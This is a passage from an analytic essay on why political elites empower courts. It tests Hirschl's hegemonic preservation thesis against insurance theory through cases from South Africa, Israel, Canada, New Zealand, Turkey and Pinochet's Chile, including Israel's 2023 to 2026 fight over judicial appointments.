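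The case also fits badly with Hirschl's condition about appointments, because the court was new and President Nelson Mandela, not de Klerk, appointed its first judges. The National Party may have trusted lawyers in general to protect property, or a court it did not control may have been the best protection it could still get. If so, controlling appointments makes the strategy more attractive but is not essential for a group that is certain to lose.

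### The property clause since 1996

Hirschl judges that the National Party won conclusively on property. LawLibrary's text of the *Expropriation Act, 2024* reproduces the property clause, section 25 of the constitution, whose wording is more balanced than his judgment suggests. No law may permit "arbitrary deprivation of property", but the state may expropriate property for a public purpose or in the public interest if it pays compensation that the owner has agreed to or a court has decided or approved. The amount must be "just and equitable", which does not guarantee the market price.

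The ANC later tried to amend the clause to expressly allow expropriation without compensation, but in December 2021 it failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in the National Assembly. The government then relied on an ordinary statute, which required only a simple majority but had to comply with the clause.

President Cyril Ramaphosa's office announced the new law in January 2025. It replaces the Expropriation Act of 1975 and allows the state to take private land without compensation in certain cases, according to JURIST's *South Africa president signs bill redefining compensation requirements for government expropriated land* (2025). In *Expropriation Act* (2025), the lawyer Tembeka Ngcukaitobi dates the president's assent to 22 December 2024.

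Lawyers disagree about how much the Act changes. Constitutionally Speaking, a South African constitutional law blog, argues that compensation must still be just and equitable, even when that amount is nothing, and that either the parties agree on the amount or a court sets it. The law firm Fasken reads the Act as generally consistent with the constitution. Its *Assessing Key Aspects of the New Expropriation Act* (2025) notes that section 19 lets either side go to court if they cannot agree on compensation, which in effect gives judges the final say.

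More than a year after the signing, the president had not set a date for the Act to take effect, according to Moonstone's *SCA's property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*. No court had interpreted it, but the Democratic Alliance and AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group, had already challenged its constitutionality. The Democratic Alliance grew out of the Democratic Party, which had pressed for a strong property clause in the negotiations of the early 1990s.

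The clause still allows redistribution, but a government with a simple majority must either find a two-thirds majority or work within the compensation rule, and property owners can appeal to a court. Hirschl says the white elite wanted to move the decision to judges, though nobody can yet say which way the judges will decide.

### Two laws on quiet nights in Israel

Israel's founders promised a constitution by October 1948, and the country still does not have a complete one. Sapir (2009), in *Constitutional Revolutions*, traces the delay largely to David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, whose governing party did not want its power limited. In 1950 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, compromised by agreeing to write the constitution chapter by chapter as basic laws. The first took eight years. The later ones dealt with institutions, and every attempt to pass a bill of rights failed. The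 Supreme Court protected rights by interpreting statutes generously, but it would not strike down a statute for violating them.

In March 1992, the Knesset passed two basic laws on rights. One protected freedom of occupation, the freedom to follow any trade or profession. The other, Human Dignity and Liberty, covered dignity, liberty, privacy, property and the right to leave and enter the country. Both allowed later laws to infringe these rights only for a worthy purpose and no more than necessary. Only 54 of the 120 members voted on Human Dignity and Liberty, which passed by 32 votes to 21 with one abstention, and most newspapers ignored it.

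Hirschl traces the reform to Israel's secular, prosperous elite, most of it Ashkenazi (Jews of European descent). This group had dominated the Knesset since 1948 and had seen no need for a bill of rights. By the 1980s it was losing ground to religious parties and to Mizrahi Jews, whose families came from the Middle East and North Africa. Goldstein also counts Arab citizens and immigrants from the former Soviet Union among the rising groups. The reform's supporters came from Likud, which was in government, and from Labor and Meretz, which were in opposition. Given this cross-party support, Hirschl thinks members of rival parties were defending a way of life they shared, rather than one party simply protecting itself from another.

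Hirschl's conditions fit Israel fairly well. The Supreme Court was widely respected and had a liberal record. Judges and lawyers held five of the nine seats on the committee that chose new judges, so politicians from the rising groups could not easily change who sat on the courts.

It is harder to show that the Knesset meant to empower the court. Of the explanations Sapir examines, he finds little support for the idea that a crisis of public trust produced a great constitutional decision, because the public hardly knew about one. He gives more weight to tactics. Amnon Rubinstein, who sponsored the reform, split a full bill of rights into four bills and pushed the ones that could pass. Equality, freedom of religion and freedom of expression dropped out because religious parties objected to them, and the sponsors agreed to describe Israel as a "Jewish and democratic" state.

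Some opponents later said that the sponsors had deceived them. Uriel Lynn, who chaired the committee in charge, had told the Knesset that "the power has not been shifted to the judiciary". Yitzhak Levi of the National Religious Party said in the committee that, as he understood it, the law on freedom of occupation would not cancel any other law, and nobody corrected him. Rubinstein denied any deception and pointed out that Levi himself had proposed a change to stop the court from overturning the law that gives every Jew a right to Israeli citizenship. Sapir accepts only a mild version of the charge, that the sponsors were trained lawyers who understood what they were doing much better than their religious colleagues did.

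Sapir accepts a version of Hirschl's explanation and thinks it worked together with the other factors. Labor's decline had made future coalitions hard to predict, so governing parties were less reluctant than usual to give up power. This fits insurance theory, which holds that politicians create strong courts because any of them may lose the next election. The growth of religious and other groups also made the old elite more willing to see the Knesset itself lose power.

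The judges took the decisive step three years later, when the Supreme Court held in the *United Mizrachi Bank* case of 1995 that the basic laws ranked above ordinary legislation and that courts could strike down laws that violated them. Human Dignity and Liberty had no clause requiring a special majority to amend it, so by the usual Israeli understanding at the time it was not entrenched. Aharon Barak, the court's president, had spent the intervening years lecturing about a "constitutional revolution", and later wrote that it had happened "quietly, almost clandestinely". The court later read some of the missing rights, including equality, into the word "dignity". By the time Sapir wrote, it had struck down five laws.

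Israel's judges mattered more than Hirschl's account allows. He treats politicians as the main actors and judges as their partners, but in Israel a few dozen politicians passed a law of uncertain meaning and the court decided what it meant. His thesis could still hold if the law's sponsors foresaw how the court would read it. Some probably did, but only a minority of the Knesset voted for the law.

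Critics of the court have since tried to reverse its gains. In July 2023 the Knesset took away the court's power to cancel government decisions as unreasonable. The court struck that law down in January 2024 by eight votes to seven. In March 2025 the Knesset gave politicians more influence on the committee that selects judges. If Hirschl's analysis is right, changing the committee makes sense, because a court with new judges can protect different people.

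### Canada and New Zealand

Hirschl attributes Canada's adoption of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982 to an English-speaking, business-oriented elite that worried about Quebec's separatist movement and the country's changing population. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau, who led the campaign, was a French-speaking Quebecer but had spent his career opposing separatism. The Charter gave many Canadians who moved to Quebec the right to send their children to English-language schools, contrary to the province's language law.

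The Charter protects some rights more firmly than others. Its "notwithstanding clause" lets the federal parliament or a province override fundamental freedoms, legal rights and equality rights for up to five years at a time, though Hirschl counted only five attempts to use it by 2000. The clause does not cover the language rights that Trudeau cared about most. Quebec could therefore set aside freedom of expression by an ordinary vote, but not the rule on English schools. This supports Hirschl's view that the Charter was partly aimed at Quebec. His case is weaker on economic elites, because public resistance kept the right to property they wanted out of the Charter.

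New Zealand fits the thesis least well. Between 1984 and 1994, its governments turned a generous welfare state into one of the most market-oriented economies in the world. Over roughly the same period, Goldstein reports, people of European descent fell from more than 90 per cent of the population to under 75 per cent. Hirschl argues that politicians and business leaders wanted to protect the economic reforms from Maori and other groups that were gaining representation. But the Bill of Rights Act of 1990 is an ordinary statute that parliament can amend by simple majority, and it does not formally let courts strike down other laws. Judges have given it more force than its text suggests, but a threatened elite that controlled parliament could have sought much stronger judicial review.

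### What the courts did with their new power

If threatened elites empowered courts because they expected favorable rulings, the courts should have ruled in their favor. Hirschl tests this in *Towards Juristocracy* by reviewing the high courts' bill-of-rights decisions in all four countries.

Hirschl chose Canada, Israel and New Zealand because all three inherited British common law and a tradition of parliamentary supremacy, and all were deeply divided societies. None changed its regime at the time of the reform, which makes it easier to separate the effects of a bill of rights from those of a new political order. But their models of judicial review differed, so he could see whether the formal strength of the courts mattered. South Africa did change its regime, and he included it as a hard case for his own view because a bill of rights should have been most likely to help the poor there.

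Hirschl sorted the claims by the kind of right involved. Negative rights, such as freedom of speech, require the state to leave people alone. Positive rights require it to provide something, such as housing or health care, and collective rights belong to groups such as trade unions. Claims based on negative rights made up 80 to 90 per cent of the cases in the four countries and succeeded far more often than the others. Criminal defendants, publishers and gay people won important cases. Unions generally did badly, and in Canada and Israel litigants used the new rights to weaken protections that unions already had. Claims for a larger share of the country's wealth mostly failed.

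Hirschl's explanation is that judges tend to understand rights as protecting private life from the state. He thinks even the victories of gay litigants fit this pattern, because the courts treated sexual orientation as a private matter. This can be a stretch. In *Vriend v. Alberta* (1998), Canada's Supreme Court ordered Alberta to add sexual orientation to its law against discrimination. Since that law applied to private employers, the ruling extended the state's reach.

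A high share of negative claims would be likely even if judges favoured redistribution, because people can only sue over the rights they have, and most bills of rights consist largely of negative ones. The difference in success rates is better evidence, although claims about speech may have succeeded more often because they rested on clearer texts and older precedents.

Hirschl then looked at whether society had become more equal. Economic inequality grew in Canada, Israel and New Zealand after the reforms, and in South Africa it remained about as high as under apartheid. Goldstein summarises the finding as a worsening in all four countries between 1980 and 2002. She considers this the one unconvincing chapter of an otherwise impressive book. She calls its argument a "claim-by-coincidence" because Hirschl names no countries without judicial review where inequality failed to rise. She also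 doubts that many people ever expected constitutional rights to redistribute wealth. New Zealand supports her first objection, because its government had been cutting the welfare state for several years before the Bill of Rights Act and would have made the country less equal even without it.

Hirschl's later work with Rosevear supports a more modest conclusion. *Constitutional Law Meets Comparative Politics* (Hirschl and Rosevear 2011) compared how far courts in different countries protect social welfare rights with how much welfare those countries provide, and found no correlation. This suggests that courts do little to bring about redistribution, but it gives no reason to blame them for inequality. An elite that relies on judges to protect its property may get less protection than it hopes for if parliament still controls the taxes and welfare budgets that affect it most.

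## Rival explanations of why rulers empower courts

Like Hirschl, insurance theorists think politicians empower courts because they expect to gain by it. But their theory requires only a party that might lose the next election, not a threatened elite.

### From durable laws to political insurance

The idea came from economics, where in 1975 William Landes and Richard Posner tried to explain why legislators tolerate independent judges. As Hirschl summarises their argument, legislators offer laws to interest groups in return for support, and a group will give more support for a law it expects to last. Independent judges make a law more durable, and therefore more valuable, because they keep enforcing the original bargain even when a new majority dislikes it, whereas judges who took orders from the current legislature could undermine it.

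Suppose a trade association expects a licensing rule to bring its members $1 million a year. Ignoring interest, it would spend up to $2 million on a rule that will end with the present parliament in two years, and up to $10 million on one that will last ten years.

This explains why legislators might want independent judges to apply their statutes, which is a smaller power than striking statutes down. It also applies to legislators everywhere, so it cannot explain why courts are more independent in some countries than in others. Mark Ramseyer, partly in work with Eric Rasmusen, added a party's chance of winning elections to the explanation. A party that expects to lose wants judges its successor will not control, but one that expects to keep winning can honour its own bargains and has little use for independent judges. One party governed Japan almost without interruption for more than four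 decades after the Second World War, and Japanese judges were less independent than judges in countries where governments regularly risked defeat.

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg extended the argument to the writing of constitutions in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (2002). He treats judicial review as insurance for politicians who may be out of office later, because it lets them challenge the government in court. In return, they have to accept limits on their own power when they win. He therefore expects drafters to create stronger courts when they are less certain who will govern.

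### A weak court or a strong one

An example with two parties, the Blues and the Greens, illustrates this. Under a weak court, the party in government does as it pleases and gets 10 points, while the opposition gets nothing. Under a strong court whose judges favour neither party, the government gets 7 points and the opposition gets 4. If *q* is the Blues' chance of losing the next election, their expected points are 10(1 − *q*) under a weak court and 7(1 − *q*) + 4*q* under a strong one.

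| Blues' chance of losing | Value of a weak court | Value of a strong court |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| 43% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 4.3 |

The Blues prefer a strong court once their chance of losing passes 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The Greens have the same payoffs and the opposite odds, so the two parties both want a strong court only when the race is close, with the Blues' chance of losing between about 43 and 57 per cent. If that chance is 90 per cent, the Blues want a strong court badly, but the Greens are very likely to win and prefer a weak one. The Blues then need the power to adopt a strong court alone, or something to offer the Greens in exchange.

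South Africa's National Party was in roughly that position in 1993. Insurance theory easily explains why the party wanted a constitutional court, but not why the ANC, which was about to win, agreed to one.

These numbers are based on the assumption that a strong court helps the opposition more than it hurts the government. If the court moved exactly 3 points from the government to the opposition, parties with even odds of winning would be indifferent, and the theory would work only if politicians were cautious enough to give up some of their winnings to avoid losing everything. The example also leaves out the court's effect on the election itself. A government in a tight race may want judges who will rule its way on candidates and ballots, and that could matter more to it than protection after the election.

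### Asia and southern Europe

Ginsburg compared three Asian countries that became democracies in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In Taiwan, one party, the Kuomintang, dominated the transition and reformed the constitution gradually. The constitutional court stayed relatively weak and dependent on politicians. Mongolia's former Communists were strong but could not dictate terms to the new opposition parties, and the court created in 1992 was partly independent. In South Korea, three parties of about equal strength were deadlocked, and the country created a fairly strong court in 1988.

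South Korea's result follows from the payoffs above. If three evenly matched parties each have a one-in-three chance of governing, a weak court is worth 3.3 points to each party and a strong court is worth 5, so each prefers a strong court even if it is not in decline.

Pedro Magalhães found a similar pattern in southern Europe, where Spain, Portugal and Greece all left dictatorship in the mid-1970s with similar legal traditions. No single party or group controlled the transition in Spain or Portugal, and both countries quickly adopted strong constitutional review. In Greece, Constantine Karamanlis's New Democracy held more than 70 per cent of assembly seats and did not have to face an election once the constitution was approved. According to Magalhães, whom Hirschl quotes, Greece was the region's only democracy without constitutional review of legislation.

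That overstates the contrast, because Greek judges may refuse to apply a law they find unconstitutional, although Greece has no constitutional court like Spain's. Portugal is also an imperfect fit. Until 1982, a council of military officers who had taken part in the revolution had the final word on whether its laws were constitutional, which looks more like an army keeping a veto than like parties insuring each other. The comparison still supports Ginsburg's main point that a party with a commanding majority sees little reason to create a strong court.

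### Where insurance and hegemonic preservation differ

Hirschl calls insurance theory a "thin" version of his own approach. He finds it convincing for new democracies, where the negotiators cannot know who will govern, but he thinks it does not account for threatened elites in stable countries. In the example, insurance theory applies when *q* is near one half, and hegemonic preservation applies when *q* keeps rising from one election to the next.

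The theories also differ on who acts to empower courts. In insurance theory it is political parties, while in Hirschl's theory it is social groups, whose members may belong to rival parties, as the secular supporters of Israel's 1992 reform did. Such a group loses little when power passes from one of its parties to another, but it may lose a great deal as other groups grow and start to vote together.

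Each theory also requires a different kind of judge. The insurance theory requires only impartial judges, because the rulers who empower the court do not know whether they will stay in power. A declining elite knows it will lose power, so it needs judges who share its outlook.

These differences suggest what to look for in a particular case:

| What to look at | Insurance | Hegemonic preservation |
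|---|---|---|
| Prospects of those who back the reform | A close race that nobody can call | A decline that they can see coming |
| Who backs it | Any party that may end up in opposition | One social group, across party lines |
| The judges they want | Judges whom neither side controls | Judges who share the old elite's outlook |
| When their own party looks secure in office | Support for the court fades | Support continues if the group is still shrinking |
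| Who tends to win in court later | Whoever is in opposition | The same group, whoever governs |

Cases are often ambiguous. In 1994 Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which had governed since 1929, gave the Supreme Court much more power and autonomy. It lost the presidency six years later. Hirschl thinks the party was trying to lock in its influence over the judiciary before its rivals took over, while other political scientists read the reform as insurance. Which reading is right depends on whether the party's leaders thought defeat likely or merely possible, and whether they chose judges for their sympathies or their independence.

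### Tests across many countries

Most of Eastern Europe got strong constitutional courts, which Elster had not expected. According to insurance theory, this happened because parliaments were fragmented and no party could count on staying in office. Ginsburg tested this by comparing features of the region's constitutional courts with the strength of the largest party in each legislature, and the results supported the theory.

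The broadest test is Ginsburg and Versteeg's *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014), which uses data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. Their statistical model compares each country with itself at other dates, which removes the effect of the country's unchanging characteristics, and allows for the influence of other countries' choices. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of constitutional review, but no general evidence that adoption results from ideas, federalism or the international spread of norms.

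This evidence counts against the view that democracies adopted judicial review because they had learned a lesson from the Second World War, a view Hirschl also rejects. It is less helpful for deciding between Hirschl and Ginsburg, because a declining elite will usually be losing elections too, and figures on party competition cannot show whether the people behind a reform were defending a party or a way of life.

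Electoral politics also does not fully explain why some countries create constitutional courts and others do not. An analysis of 172 countries between 1947 and 2019, a period with 80 new constitutional courts, found that common-law countries were less likely to create one, even after accounting for electoral politics. Electoral uncertainty may lead politicians to accept judicial review, while legal tradition influences which judges they entrust with it.

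Constitutional review in dictatorships is harder for insurance theory to explain, because a ruler who does not risk losing elections has no electoral loss to insure against. Ginsburg and Versteeg note in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three quarters of the constitutions now in force provide for such review, and many of those constitutions belong to countries that are not democracies.

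Economists have suggested that rulers may also empower courts to reassure investors and to monitor officials. Inspecting every office is expensive, but citizens who can sue will expose officials who ignore the law. Hirschl objects that prosperous democracies did both for decades without judicial review, and that these motives don't explain why a country empowers its courts when it does. These objections work well for Canada but are weaker for a dictatorship that needs to attract foreign capital in a particular year, because that need could explain the timing.

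### Turkey and the problem of disloyal courts

Writers on Turkey have often applied Hirschl's thesis to its Constitutional Court, which dates from the constitution that followed the 1960 military coup. In the usual account, the secular officers and officials who had long run the republic relied on the court to constrain elected governments with religious or rural support.

The most far-reaching power the court has claimed is to review constitutional amendments. The 1982 constitution, written under military rule, let it check only whether parliament had followed the right procedure. The judges interpreted this power broadly enough to examine the substance of amendments as well, as Tommasini (2024) notes in *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments*. In 2008 they annulled amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities, although more than 400 of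 the 550 members of parliament had voted for them.

*The hegemonic preservation thesis revisited* argues that the court's claim to this power only appears to fit Hirschl's model. It attributes Turkey's repeated constitutional crises partly to the 1982 constitution's weakness as a source of shared norms, rather than to judges having too much power. Its alternative is the German jurist Carl Schmitt's theory that the sovereign is whoever decides when the normal rules stop applying.

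The 1982 constitution supports the objection in one respect, because its military authors had withheld the power that the judges later used. But the headscarf ruling defended secularism, as the old elite would have wanted. Turkey therefore casts more doubt on Hirschl's account of how courts get their power than on his account of who benefits.

Courts elsewhere have also taken powers that nobody gave them. By Tommasini's initial estimate, about two thirds of the courts that can review constitutional amendments established that power themselves, and many of the rest have stretched it beyond the text. He found that judges in Colombia, India and Malaysia avoided retaliation from politicians by announcing the new power in minor cases, in rulings whose outcome pleased the dominant coalition, or at times when political competition was strong and an attack on the court was unlikely. Israel's Supreme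 Court did something similar in 1995, when it claimed the power to strike down laws but upheld the law under review.

Judges who want to avoid retaliation will be most careful with a government that has a large, united majority, which is also the government a defeated elite has most to fear from. Courts protect defeated elites more dependably where power is divided, because no single party can easily punish the court.

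Hirschl could reply that his thesis never required judges to be obedient. He expects them to help a declining elite because they share its background, not because they owe it anything. The thesis also concerns what elites expected when they empowered a court, and those expectations could have been wrong. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to refute. If loyal rulings confirm it and disloyal ones count as bad luck, later rulings cannot test it, and the only evidence left is what the founders said and did at the time.

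### Israel's conflict over its Supreme Court since 2023

In 2023 a coalition of right-wing and religious parties governed Israel. Much of its support came from groups that Hirschl had described as rising. The coalition tried to take control of judicial appointments and curb judicial review. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and it passed only a narrower law that barred courts from overturning government decisions as unreasonable, which the court struck down in 2024. In 2025 the coalition changed the committee that selects judges.

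The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset defends judicial appointments law in High Court filing* describes how the law changed the committee that appoints judges. Under the old rules, its nine members were three Supreme Court justices, two ministers, two members of the Knesset and two representatives of the Bar Association. Appointing a Supreme Court justice took seven votes, so the three justices could block any candidate by voting together. The new law replaced the Bar's representatives with two lawyers, one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition. It also lowered the threshold to five votes and required support from both political blocs, but not from any of the judges. It was to take effect only when the next Knesset began its term.

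Supporters of the reform accuse the court of protecting an old elite. Law & Liberty's *Israel's Juristocracy*, an essay on the 2024 ruling, bases this case on Hirschl. It argues that secular Ashkenazi Israelis began moving power away from elected officials when they lost the 1977 election. Days before the new right-wing government took office, the outgoing cabinet gave the committee that funds universities autonomy over its budget. The same group later defended "professional" judicial appointments because it expected professional judges to share its values. By 2022, 84 per cent of left-wing voters trusted the Supreme Court, compared with 26 per cent of right-wing voters.

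The essay also treats the judges themselves as an outgoing majority. Two of the eight who struck down the 2023 law had already retired when the ruling came out, which was legal because judges may still issue rulings for a limited time after they retire. The essay concludes that the eight bound a court on which their side no longer had a majority.

Opponents accuse the coalition of trying to entrench itself through the judges it would appoint. When all 11 sitting justices heard petitions against the new law in June 2026, the court's president, Isaac Amit, warned that within 15 years politicians alone would have chosen the whole Supreme Court. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court raises concerns over biased judges after committee overhaul* also reports the attorney general's argument that the law damages judicial independence so badly that it cannot stand, even as an amendment to a basic law. Justice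 Alex Stein suggested that lower-court judges hoping for promotion would start writing rulings to please politicians. The Knesset answered that neither bloc could appoint a justice alone, and that lawmakers were entitled to risk some loss of professional quality for greater public trust and a more diverse bench.

The accusations are compatible. Hirschl's thesis may explain why one group came to dominate the court, but that does not mean politicians should choose the judges instead.

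The 2025 law also looks like insurance, because it gave a bloc in opposition a veto over appointments. Under the old rules, such a bloc usually had one member on the committee and could not block an appointment. In 2023 the coalition had wanted the government of the day to control appointments, but in 2025 it settled for a rule that would also protect it if it lost the coming election. Fear of defeat may explain the change, but so may the protests, which had made the original plan too politically damaging.

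Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc did lose its majority in the election of 27 October 2026, winning 53 of the 120 seats. The parties opposed to it won 67, including 19 held by Arab parties. Most party leaders refuse to govern with the Arab parties, so Netanyahu has stayed on as caretaker prime minister, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws*. The 67 opposing members can still legislate together, and they replaced the speaker of the Knesset and began to repeal the 2025 law before anyone had formed a government.

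Yariv Levin, the outgoing justice minister, told the Knesset that repeal would bring back the Bar Association's conflicts of interest and a system of "friends appointing friends" (Baruch 2026, *Judicial reform laws headed for repeal*). The repeal's sponsors reply that the old arrangement lasted more than 70 years and that the amendment they want to repeal could leave judges identified with one political camp.

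The new majority wants to restore the justices' veto, although it could try to keep more influence over appointments. Hirschl's thesis predicts this if the majority's secular members still regard the judges as their own. But one of the bill's sponsors, Ahmad Tibi, belongs to an Arab party, and Arab citizens are among the groups whose growth supposedly worried the old elite. Insurance theory explains his support more easily, because a minority that rarely governs has good reason to want a court that can restrain majorities. It may also explain his partners' support, since they have 67 votes but no agreed government and cannot be sure of holding power for long.

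Whatever its makers intended, the 2025 law was poorly protected against repeal. The repeal bill passed its first reading on 30 November by 60 votes to 4, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading*. That was one vote short of an absolute majority of the Knesset, but it was enough. A week later a committee approved the bill for its last two votes, according to Israel National News' *Bill to repeal change Judicial Selection Committee composition approved in committee* (2026). A later majority could undo the repeal just as easily. Most members of the outgoing coalition boycotted the committee hearings, and one of its leaders, Gideon Sa'ar, warned that "much more radical" proposals would follow, as Ettinger (2026) reports in *גוש איזנקוט מתקדם בביטול מהפכת לוין* ("Eisenkot's bloc advances the repeal of Levin's revolution").

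## How Chile's 1980 constitution held back elected majorities

The generals who governed Chile from 1973 to 1990 made their rules harder to undo than Israel's law on choosing judges, which a simple majority could begin to repeal. They combined appointed senators, high voting thresholds, an unusual electoral system and an army whose commander the president could not dismiss. A coalition of their opponents won the presidency with 55 per cent of the vote, but it could not pass even an ordinary law without votes from outside the coalition.

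The armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, a socialist who had won the presidency three years earlier with 36 per cent of the vote, on 11 September 1973. The heads of the army, navy, air force and national police formed a junta and took over the power to make laws and change the constitution. General Augusto Pinochet, the army's commander, became president in December 1974.

### Seven years of drafting

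Within two weeks of the coup, the junta had a commission working on a new constitution. Montes and Vial (2005), in *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile*, describe a group of eight lawyers who met behind closed doors under Enrique Ortúzar, a former justice minister. Quevedo (2025) finds that an authoritarian camp among the drafters dominated a moderate one.

Jouineau (2001), in *La Constitución chilena de 1980*, counts 417 drafting sessions in five years. The range of opinion among the drafters narrowed over that time. The two members from the Christian Democratic Party, the main party of the centre, left in 1976, partly in protest at the suppression of political parties. Another member had to leave because he advised the air force commander, who had clashed with Pinochet. Pinochet chose their replacements.

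The commission's most influential member was Jaime Guzmán, a 27-year-old law professor at the time of the coup. He led *gremialismo*, a Catholic conservative movement that began among students and wanted to keep party politics out of universities, trade unions and other associations. *Jaime Guzmán, Gremialismo, and the Ideological Origins of the 1980 Constitution* (Castro, 2022) calls him the main architect of the new order but not its only author. In an interview in *El miedo y otros escritos* (Centro de Estudios Públicos, 2022), Guzmán remembered the work as extraordinarily absorbing because the commission could rethink all of the country's institutions.

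For years the government said it had goals but no deadlines. On 9 July 1977, in a speech on Chacarillas hill in Santiago that Guzmán had helped to write, Pinochet spoke of a timetable for the first time, according to *La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile* (Valenzuela 1997). He promised a democracy that would be "authoritarian, protected, integrating, technified and of authentic social participation". *How Augusto Pinochet's Constitution Came into Existence* (Rinke and Kressel 2022) explains that the commission took "authoritarian" to mean that the armed forces would stand above the other branches of the state, and "protected" to mean that no party could redistribute wealth. It also points to pressure from abroad. A car bomb in Washington had killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean diplomat, in September 1976, and the United States had cut off military aid.

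The commission delivered its draft in August 1978. Pinochet passed it to the Council of State, an advisory body under the conservative former president Jorge Alessandri, which spent almost two years making it milder. The Council's version required the armed forces to obey the elected president. In July 1980, the junta took the text back. With help from Guzmán and the interior minister, Sergio Fernández, it restored the authoritarian clauses in about a month, and Alessandri resigned.

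### The plebiscite of 1980

Pinochet announced the finished text in August and called a vote on it for 11 September, the seventh anniversary of the coup. The official result was 67 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against.

Montes and Vial list the defects of the vote on the constitution. Parties were illegal, the press was censored, and television overwhelmingly favoured the government. Voting was compulsory, but there was no electoral register, so nobody knew how many people should have voted at each polling station. The government had appointed all the officials who ran the stations and counted the votes, and no independent body supervised them. The Catholic bishops asked for minimum conditions for a valid vote, but the government ignored their request.

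Eduardo Frei, the Christian Democrat who had been president before Allende, objected in a speech that the ballot question asked citizens to approve a constitution and choose a president with the same vote. Gazmuri, Arancibia and Góngora reprint the speech in *Eduardo Frei Montalva*. The constitution's transitional articles kept Pinochet in office for most of the 1980s, then let the junta nominate a single candidate for another eight years, subject to a plebiscite. Voters who liked the permanent rules but wanted Pinochet to leave could not express both views.

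Rinke and Kressel think that most voters probably supported the constitution. They still deny that this made it legitimate, because voters lived under a violent dictatorship that offered no other way out, and hundreds of thousands of exiles could not vote.

### Guzmán's playing field

In a 1979 article, *El camino político* ("The Political Road"), Guzmán wrote that if adversaries came to govern, the constitution should constrain them to follow a course not very different from the one he and his allies would want. He compared the constitution to a playing field that leaves the players so few options that doing anything else becomes extremely difficult.

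Few constitution-makers have so openly described a transitive commitment, meaning one that binds other people. The passage is about what others will be able to do in office, and it does not appeal to the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, or to a nation's wish to restrain itself.

Guzmán argued that adversaries should accept this because certain rights come from God and exist before the state, which can recognise them but not grant or remove them. He counted property, free enterprise and parents' right to educate their children among them. Castro traces the idea to Catholic teaching, which had long held that a majority's will must respect natural law. Guzmán also held that the state should do only what families, associations and businesses cannot do for themselves. If that is true, a majority that nationalises a factory exceeds its authority, and a constitution that stops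 it protects a right the majority never had the power to remove. But Chileans who disagreed about property had no reason to accept the premise, and three quarters of voters in the parliamentary elections of the late 1960s had supported parties that wanted to redistribute wealth.

Castro argues that Guzmán was not simply an enemy of democracy. Some of Pinochet's supporters wanted him to stay in power indefinitely, or to create a parliament of trade unions and regional bodies on the model of Franco's Spain. Guzmán opposed both ideas. In a memorandum to the junta, he said that its rule was clearly temporary and that Chileans would again elect their leaders by universal suffrage. He also advised it to build a civic movement that would be the majority when elections returned.

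It is doubtful that the men who approved the text in 1980 were an outgoing elite, since Pinochet was at the height of his power. Valenzuela believes that Pinochet meant to serve two full terms and shaped the permanent rules to give extra strength to a president who also commanded the army. Like the Blues with 70 seats, Pinochet could add locks against a distant future while giving up little. Guzmán's article shows that at least one of his advisers was already thinking about that future. The government became an outgoing elite in the full sense only in October 1988, when Pinochet lost the plebiscite on his second term.

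### Appointed senators, generals and judges

The permanent constitution gave the Senate nine designated senators, who served for eight years alongside the elected ones. Officially they were there to bring a neutral and mature voice to the chamber. Pastor (2004), in *Origins of the Chilean Binominal Election System*, sets out who appointed them, and who appointed the seven judges of the Constitutional Court:

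| Appointed by | Designated senators | Constitutional Court judges |
|---|---|---|
| President | 2 (a former university rector and a former minister) | 1 |
| Supreme Court | 3 (two of its former judges and a former comptroller general) | 3 |
| National Security Council | 4 (a former commander of the army, navy, air force and police) | 2 |
| Senate | None | 1 |

All nine appointed senators had to come from a small group of former senior officials, such as former comptrollers general, who had audited the public accounts and checked whether government decrees were legal. After sixteen years of military rule, many of those eligible owed their careers to the junta. Pinochet oversaw the first appointments before he left office and aimed to give the right a majority in the Senate. The appointees had eight-year terms and could sit until 1998.

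Former presidents who had governed for at least six years received a lifetime seat in the Senate. Pinochet took his in March 1998. His elected successor, Patricio Aylwin, did not qualify because a 1989 agreement had cut his term to four years. Right-wing parties offered to amend the constitution to give him a seat too, but he declined.

The National Security Council originally had seven members: the president, the presidents of the Senate and the Supreme Court, and the four commanders, so the officers could outvote the civilians. A 1989 reform added the comptroller general, which gave the civilians and the officers four members each. The constitution's original text let the Council object to any act it considered a grave threat to national security or the institutional order. Montes and Vial point out that the Spanish verb used for "object", *representar*, means to deny an act any legal effect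 in Chilean administrative law, so the officers had something close to a veto over the government. By 2005 the Council had never used this power.

The Council also protected the commanders' own jobs. Earlier presidents could dismiss them at will. Under the new rules, the president chose each commander from the five most senior officers of the service and could not remove him without the Council's consent. Consent required a majority of five of the eight members, so the four civilians could not approve a dismissal unless at least one commander voted with them. Pinochet stayed on as head of the army until 1998. Aylwin hinted that he should resign but could not make him.

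The Constitutional Court could strike down existing laws, presidential decrees and bills that Congress was still debating, and nobody could appeal its decisions. Five of its seven judges came from the Supreme Court and the Security Council, neither of which had an elected majority, and Pinochet had overseen the appointment of all seven by 1990. This meets Hirschl's condition that a threatened elite should control appointments to the court. But the judges' terms were staggered, so Pinochet's influence over the court would weaken with time, and later governments gradually changed its membership.

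The court also enforced Article 8, which was aimed at Marxists and outlawed parties and people who promoted class struggle or a totalitarian state. The article's supporters cited West Germany, whose constitution allowed a ban on parties that tried to abolish the democratic order.

### Thresholds for changing the rules

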